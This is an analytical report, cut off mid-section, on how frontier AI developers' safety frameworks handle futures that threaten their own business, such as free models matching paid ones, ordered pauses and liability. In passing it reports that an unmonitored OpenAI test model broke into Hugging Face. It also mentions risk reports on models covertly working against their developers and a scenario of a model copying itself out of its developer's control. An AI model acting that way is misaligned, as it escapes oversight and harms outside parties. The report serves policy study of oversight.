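# How AI developers' planning documents handle futures that threaten their own business model

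## The documents and the business they assume

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published documents describing which dangerous abilities they will test for as those models improve, what protections they will add, and sometimes when they would stop. Companies write some of these documents by choice and others because the law now requires them. In this report, "planning document" covers both kinds and means any public text in which a developer says what it will do in a possible future.

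Most of the futures in these documents involve a model endangering the public. Other plausible futures would threaten the developer's business. Free models might do customers' work about as well as the models it sells, a government might order it to stop, or courts and legislatures might make it pay for the harm its models cause. How the documents treat these cases matters to more than shareholders, because the companies pay for their safeguards with revenue from that business.

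Five developers matter most for this question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to frontier models. Meta and xAI build them too, but their income comes partly or mainly from elsewhere, which makes them useful comparisons.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including ones from the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver. They tend to include capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, limits on release, and conditions for halting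 development or release.

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. OpenAI applied one to its model Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The upper threshold in each is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

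On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested Astra was near the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused its largest training run and required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, with a computing overhead of roughly 20%. OpenAI also required the monitoring because an unreleased, unmonitored model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

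So the "if" and the "then" both had consequences, and the "then" cost money. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

The developer can also change the rules. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes testing worse, which may well be right, but it could make this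 change only because the policy is voluntary and not a law.

The entries below describe the five frameworks as of early December 2026. The Meta and xAI entries use the 2025 texts, which either company may have revised since.

| Developer | Framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, dated 15 April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
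| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, published 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | published February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | published August 2025 |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary by Frontier Risk, version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level, and raised the security standard for misuse risks.

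### Roadmaps and risk reports

Two newer kinds of document accompany Anthropic's framework, both dating from a rewrite of the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. All full-time employees can read it, along with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. The public gets a redacted version. The policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company will grade itself against them.

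Some of the goals are specific. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October.

Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a risk report describing the dangers its models currently pose, the evidence about their capabilities, the safeguards in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and then pass it to the board and the trust. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, spends about sixty pages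 on whether its models might covertly work against their developers or users, and includes a review of that argument by Claude, the company's own model. OpenAI publishes something narrower, its Preparedness findings, with each frontier release.

Outsiders have some say. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and other non-public data, and METR published its verdict on one part in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models it considered were low but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The policy, though, asks reviewers whether a report holds enough information to assess "the identified risks", and Anthropic identifies those risks itself. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute,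 similarly argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that roadmaps and risk reports add transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The frameworks that laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer:

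- draws on recognised standards and uses outside assessors;
- sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, and chooses safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the danger from its own internal use of its models.

The statute defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

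SB 53 differs from a voluntary policy because it requires a company to follow its framework. The company still chooses most of its promises, but the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company may also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, so it requires much the same framework. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations run up to $3 million.

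The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter write a Safety and Security Framework for the European Commission's AI Office. Every framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company defines tiers of risk, states which it will accept, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still binds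 it.

Developers have mostly responded to these laws with separate documents. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy for the catastrophic risks it ranks highest and addresses California's SB 53 elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, addresses SB 53 and also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code calls for. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anyone looking for a company's plans may therefore have to read several documents with different legal force.

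None of the three regimes requires a developer to say what it would do if its income collapsed. The EU Code comes nearest, since signatories must give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power, but they don't have to say where the money will come from.

### How the developers earn their money

The basic product is access to a closed model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's, and customers pay a subscription or a charge that rises with use. Many customers could switch to a rival with modest effort, so a developer protects its prices by training a better model every few months to stay ahead. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, and developers have to secure much of it before they know what the next model will earn, so they rely on investors and long contracts in the meantime.

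Anthropic's finances show the pattern most clearly, because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures from the company's amended prospectus. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months, and roughly 250 of them had brought in more than $10 million each. Yet the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The prospectus attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term deals, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

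That price difference gives a growing company good reason to sign long contracts, and Anthropic has signed many. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though this comparison overstates the burden because the payments stretch over about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to around $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of revenue at the current rate. The total is manageable if sales keep growing at anything like their recent pace, but most of it would presumably still be due if sales stalled.

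Investors' valuation of Anthropic before its IPO filing already assumed this growth. It was $965 billion, which The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* put at about 22 times annualised revenue. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, but it must still pay for its computing contracts.

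OpenAI sells access in much the same way. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose search and advertising income could support an AI business through bad years. Alphabet also supplies its rival Anthropic. About $121.3 billion of Anthropic's commitments are to Google's cloud, so financial trouble at Anthropic would also hurt Google.

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. For years it released its Llama models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone could download and run the trained parameters, so Meta could not charge for each use or withdraw them. Such a company has less to lose from free competition and may even gain from it. xAI is now part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which has quite different customers and also rents out computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from the adviser Cape Fear Advisors, cites an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus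 to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Part of the group's income therefore depends on a competitor's demand for computing.

A business-threatening future is a plausible future in which a developer could no longer make money by selling access to ever better closed models. One such future is open-weight parity, in which freely downloadable models do customers' work about as well as the best models for sale. Customers could then run a free model themselves or rent one from any host, so a developer could charge little more than it costs to run its own model.

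A pause would disrupt continuity because the developer could not train or release its next model but would still have to pay for its data centres. Companies sometimes pause voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A company that pauses voluntarily chooses when the pause starts, what it covers and when it ends, but it might choose none of these under a pause mandate, a legal order or rule that stops it from training, using or releasing certain models.

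Liability for harm caused by its models would raise a developer's costs. The developer would have to cover expected compensation claims on top of its computing bill, by raising prices or accepting lower margins. It could reduce those claims by selling less to the riskiest users or spending more on safeguards. A single claim too large for its revenue or insurance to cover would be harder to handle.

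## When a gap in a plan counts as a blind spot

No planning document covers everything, and most omissions are harmless. A blind spot is a plausible and serious future that falls within a plan's purpose but that the plan leaves out or treats lightly. To apply this definition, an outsider needs standards for what counts as plausible, serious, lightly treated and within the plan's purpose.

A future is plausible if it has already happened on a smaller scale, if independent forecasters give it a real chance, or if the company warns of it elsewhere. It is serious if it would make the company break at least one of its safety promises.

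It is harder to settle whether a gap falls within a document's purpose. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and falling revenue is not one of them. But Anthropic also promises there to maintain safeguards that cost money, including access controls, bug bounties and continual monitoring for new ways around its filters. A loss of revenue falls within the policy's purpose if it would leave the company unable to keep a particular promise in the text. Without that limit, any misfortune that hurt the company would count.

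"Blind spot" describes the document, not the executives' state of mind. The document would look the same whether they had discussed the missing future at length, never thought of it, or avoided looking into it because the answer would be unwelcome (what psychologists and economists call motivated ignorance).

### Four gaps that only look like blind spots

A plan can reasonably omit matters that lie outside its purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, while a minority add subjects such as unlawful discrimination at scale. A framework without a section on discrimination has a narrower purpose. Bankruptcy is a harder case because the weights of a frontier model would be among a bankrupt developer's most valuable assets. Creditors would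 want to sell them, possibly to a buyer with much weaker security. A policy about protecting the weights should therefore cover their sale, even if it leaves the rest of the bankruptcy to the finance department.

A company may also cover a matter in another document, as Anthropic does with legal requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and treated a commitment that had moved to a companion document as relocated rather than removed. This can be hard to judge when earlier versions are missing. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that hosts it, so a reader can confirm that a commitment is there now but can't check how its wording has changed.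 To fill a gap in a plan for dealing with a danger, the other document must also contain a response, not just a warning to investors.

A company may also have a plan that it keeps private. Anthropic allows itself to redact its risk reports to protect confidential business information, among other reasons, though it discloses that each redaction exists. A developer would have good reason to keep a plan for running out of money secret. If it published the cash balance at which it would start selling assets, lenders and customers might leave early and cause the failure. Silence is therefore weak evidence that no plan exists. The company could still disclose that it has a plan, who approved it and when they last reviewed it.

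In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a similar compromise for AI emergencies. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, which could be open to everyone. Companies would file their intended responses, and access to these could be restricted. Without such a registry, an outsider who finds no plan can conclude only that the company hasn't published one.

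Finally, a company may leave out a future because it thinks that future is improbable. That can be a good reason, but safety frameworks exist largely to deal with improbable events. If a developer plans for a model helping someone start a pandemic, low probability alone doesn't justify ignoring a halt to its own sales. The developer could reasonably argue, though, that a halt would do far less harm than a pandemic.

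The judgement can also go out of date. In 2025 a developer could reasonably doubt that the US government would order a leading model off the market. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings from a non-profit, reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. It is harder to defend leaving the possibility out of a document revised after that. A company that still thinks a repeat is unlikely can say so and explain why in a sentence, which gives readers a chance to disagree.

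### Five questions and four grades

Five questions show how fully a document deals with any given future:

1. Does the company name the future?
2. Does it state a trigger, meaning something observable that would show the future had arrived?
3. Does it state a response?
4. Does it say who decides, and who bears the cost?
5. Do its answers fit what it says elsewhere, for example to investors or legislators?

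Mengesha's proposed filings would contain much the same elements: the threshold for acting, the action, and the resources the company has committed to it. The answers lead to one of four grades.

| Grade | What the company's text contains |
|---|---|
| Omitted | No reference to the future |
| Mentioned | The future by name, but no trigger or no response |
| Conditional | A trigger and a response, but no clear decision-maker or payer, or a response that depends on what others do |
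| Planned | A trigger, a response, a decision-maker and a payer |

A complete plan earns the top grade only if it is consistent with the company's other texts. If the company tells investors something incompatible with the plan, the grade falls to conditional, because outsiders can't know which text the company would follow. A future can be a blind spot only if it is graded omitted or mentioned. It must also be plausible, serious and within the document's purpose, and the reader must have looked for it in the company's other documents.

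The grades measure how specific a text is, so a foolish plan can earn the top grade. Assigning them also takes judgement. Zhu had a language model repeat the coding of 710 commitments three times and measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change to a commitment was material, but 0.76 to 0.80 on whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. Choosing between "mentioned" and "conditional" takes similar judgement and will presumably cause similar disagreements. People might disagree more than repeated runs of one model, and no second person coded Zhu's material independently.

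### Stolen weights as a trial case

Theft of model weights is a good test case because developers discuss it openly and hardly anyone disputes that it belongs in a safety framework. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy handles some parts of the problem better than others.

Prevention at the lower level does well, with a grade of "planned". Anthropic names theft as a route to catastrophe. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes security controls. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the officer must also see that the policy gets enough resources, so the company bears the cost. This fits Anthropic's commitment under the EU Code of Practice, which, in wording reproduced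 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), commits signatories to adequate cybersecurity for models and physical infrastructure over the whole life of a model.

For models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, a level that the research organisation RAND defined to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plan for these models is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

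The policy has much less about a successful theft. It contains no trigger for discovering one and no account of whom Anthropic would warn or how it would limit the damage. The grade is "mentioned", but that doesn't yet make the gap a blind spot. California's SB 53 requires the company to explain how it responds to critical safety incidents, so the compliance framework may fill part of the gap. Anthropic would also have good reason to hide the details from thieves.

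A successful theft could also hurt Anthropic's business, but the policy doesn't mention this. If someone put the stolen weights online, anyone with enough hardware could run the model without paying the company.

Mengesha finds the same imbalance across the industry. Frameworks have clear internal triggers for adding safeguards or withholding a model, but little on how to respond once prevention has failed. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. He attributes the gap mainly to incentives. All of society would benefit from better preparation, but the developer would pay for it and give up some useful vagueness in dealing with regulators and rivals.

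### Firms that already plan for their own failure

For more than a decade, financial regulators have asked banks to plan for the end of their own business, so it may be reasonable to ask the same of other companies.

A reverse stress test starts with the failure of a business and works back to the events that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and estimates the loss. The UK's Financial Services Authority introduced a requirement for reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis, and its successors kept it. A firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high by the firm's own standards, the firm must take effective steps to prevent or reduce that risk.

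Regulators consider a business plan to have failed when the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer carry on its activities, which can happen before it runs out of capital. The firm's senior management or board must review the results.

There is little evidence on whether these tests prevent failures, because research has dealt mostly with the mathematics of finding the likeliest ruinous scenario and firms rarely publish their results. Still, an AI developer could easily adopt the method. Anthropic, for example, could start from a quarter in which it couldn't meet its computing contracts and work out how far prices would have to fall, how long a halt would have to last, or how large a court judgment would have to be to cause this.

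The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks in the United States to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and without wider damage. Each plan has a public part and a confidential part. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly find a plan not credible and the bank doesn't fix it, they can raise the bank's capital requirements, restrict its growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. That December they found that Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short, and barred the bank from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries until it fixed the remaining faults.

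Living wills seem to have changed what investors expect. In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, Cetorelli and Traina (2018) compared affected banks with a weighted mix of unaffected ones chosen to resemble them. They estimated that requiring living wills raised a bank's cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points a year, and they interpreted this as a sign that investors were counting less on a government rescue. But authorities may not follow the plans. Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank collapsed in March 2023, they arranged a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS.

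Climate scenario disclosure is the closest parallel to the situation of AI developers, because it deals with a future in which customers or governments turn against a firm's main product. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an industry group set up by the international Financial Stability Board, recommended that companies describe how well their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including at least one that limits warming to 2°C or less. For an oil company, that is a scenario in which the world buys much less oil. Britain later made such disclosure compulsory for many large companies, and the international reporting standard IFRS S2, issued in 2023, includes a similar requirement.

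Companies often skipped this question while answering easier ones. In its 2020 status report, the task force found that only about one company in fifteen had disclosed how resilient its strategy was, the lowest rate for any of its eleven recommendations. Three years later, it found that 4% of companies had followed all eleven. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler et al., 2022) used a language model to analyse the reports of companies that publicly supported the task force, and concluded that the support was mostly cheap talk and that companies chose to report mainly less important information.

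These studies measure different things, so they can't show which requirement works best. But regulators could reject a bank's living will and penalise the bank, while companies making early climate disclosures largely chose what to include. The AI frameworks are more like the climate disclosures, since developers still write most of their own promises, even where the law now enforces them. A fair objection to the comparison with banks is that governments impose these duties because a bank's collapse can bring down other banks and hurt depositors. A developer's collapse would matter in a similar way only if it left dangerous models unguarded or damaged many other firms.

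### What outside ratings cover

If a developer's own survival belonged in a safety framework, outside raters would probably look for it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has produced the most detailed grading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries. The scale SaferAI used earlier that year ran from 0%, for a practice the framework did not mention, to 100%, for exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

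Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall lay in practices that at least one competitor had already adopted. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues caution that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

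For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, which include governance and current harms as well as safety frameworks. They relied on public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and a company's grade depends partly on whether it agrees with the institute, because companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call the institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

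AI Lab Watch (2025), an older scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has a separate category for planning, which makes up only 6% of the total score.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3), July 2026 | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, overall, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, planning, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 27% | 14% |
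| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 17% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 21% | 26% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 5% | 0% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 3% | 0% |

All these ratings describe frameworks at one moment. Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually. A future missing from the current version may have been in the previous one, so each grade based on the five questions needs a version and a date.

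None of the institute's 37 indicators concerns a company's ability to stay in business. The closest one measures whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and a company could do well on that without knowing how it would pay for safeguards in a slump. Stelling and colleagues report their results under thirteen headings, from risk modelling to board oversight, and none is about the developer's finances. One of SaferAI's criteria is having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. In 2025 scores reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic got 75% on it and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all got zero. But that criterion covers the officer's budget, not the company's sources of money.

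METR compares frameworks without scoring them. Its list of nine common elements includes accountability and a process for updates, but not the developer's solvency. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the institute's index for judging a vendor's governance. A customer choosing a vendor would normally also want to know whether it will still be in business in three years.

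The raters don't depend on sales of closed models, yet they leave out the same subject as the developers. That counts against treating the omission alone as a sign of commercial motive. The omission fits better with a shared view that safety frameworks are about dangerous models, not companies in trouble. But the raters aren't fully independent evidence, because they mostly grade what developers have chosen to publish. SaferAI also borrowed criteria from finance, where firms routinely plan for their own failure, but apparently left that practice out.

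Auditors will soon face the same choice about what to examine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors check only what the frameworks already cover, they too will have no reason to ask how a developer whose revenue had collapsed would pay for its safeguards.

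## Free models that match the ones for sale

Whether open-weight models match the best models for sale depends on the customer's work. For a bank that uses a model to sort incoming emails, a free model matches as soon as it sorts them well enough, even if the newest closed model is far better at mathematics. A drug company that wants the best available help with hard research may never find a free model that matches. Free models therefore catch up at different times for different jobs, and a developer's income depends on how much of its customers' spending goes to jobs that free models can't yet do.

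Other developments can look like parity. The lag between open and closed models can shrink from six months to three while the newest closed model still does valuable things that no free model can. If progress has sped up, three months may bring more improvement than six used to. Prices can fall because chips get cheaper or because closed developers undercut each other. A free model can also equal a closed one on published tests but do worse on a customer's own documents and software.

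An open model's weights are free to download, but running the model costs money. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Anyone who downloads a model of that size has to buy or rent the hardware to run it. So even if free models fully matched closed ones, the price of a closed model wouldn't fall to zero.

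### How far behind the free models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by one day each day since. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

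The lag at release has gone up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That possibility matters more for judging danger than for sales, since customers can't buy an unreleased model.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

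Two government bodies have tested slightly older models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 after its release in June. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Epoch AI lists its general estimates over time in *Open-weight models*.

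| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average, general index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January 2026, general index | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
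| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tests | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmark results is a good reason to distrust claims that free models match paid ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, and private questions make both harder. If the private results are closer to customers' experience, free models are further behind than the public results suggest.

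There is also no clear sign that the general lag is disappearing. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months to four. Its average gap since January is 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so four months is still a full product generation. In cybersecurity, AISI did find that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. It is unclear whether free models lag more in hacking than in ordinary work. Comparing Barry's result with Raschka's suggests that they do, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

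### Prices and customers

Open models are much cheaper to use. *The state of open source AI* (2026) is by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software. It put the best open model in September three points behind the leading closed model on an Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. An open model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 cost 30% as much. These are list prices per unit of text, so a cheaper model can cost more per finished job if it writes more text or fails more often.

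Mozilla also estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. If that is right, open models already come close to matching closed ones on a lot of office work. Closed models would keep their advantage mainly on long, difficult jobs, for which customers presumably pay the most.

Evidence on market share is thin. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that DeepSeek received 4.0% of traffic to AI platforms in June 2026, down from 5.3% a year earlier. But the data count visits to DeepSeek's own service and exclude companies that run its weights on their own machines, the use that most threatens closed developers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in late July that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium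 prices.

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the quarter in which Moonshot launched Kimi K3. This growth is the best evidence that free models don't yet match the ones for sale, but Anthropic's market share could still be falling if demand for all models is growing faster.

Closed developers have also survived something like parity before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks and scored OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 in December 2024. By then OpenAI was already selling a stronger model, o1. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also from Interconnects, forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation and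 that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

### What a shorter lead costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the lag matters so much to a closed developer. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns nothing beyond its running costs once a free model matches it. The developer must recover the $3 billion during its lead:

| Lead over the best free model | Earnings needed per month, after running costs |
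|---|---|
| 12 months | $250 million |
| 6 months | $500 million |
| 3 months | $1 billion |

The example overstates the developer's losses in some ways. Customers don't all leave on the day a free model catches up, because they have contracts, tested software and staff who know the product. Some will pay for support, reliability and security. Suppose the developer keeps earning $100 million a month for nine months after its three-month lead ends. With that extra $900 million, it needs $700 million a month during the lead, which is still almost three times the figure for a 12-month lead. Work on one model may also make the next one cheaper to train.

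In other ways the example is too favorable, since it leaves out failed training runs, salaries and long computing contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.65 billion a month. A company of that size could earn $1 billion a month from a model, but Anthropic's revenue also had to cover all its other costs, and it still made an operating loss.

A short lead also makes safety delays more expensive. Suppose the developer spends an extra month on testing before release, and the free rival still arrives on the same date. If the lead was 12 months, the developer now has 11, and the earnings it needs rise from $250 million a month to about $273 million. If the lead was three months, it now has two, and the earnings it needs rise from $1 billion a month to $1.5 billion. An if-then commitment that a company could easily afford in 2024 might therefore be very costly to keep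 once free models follow closely.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

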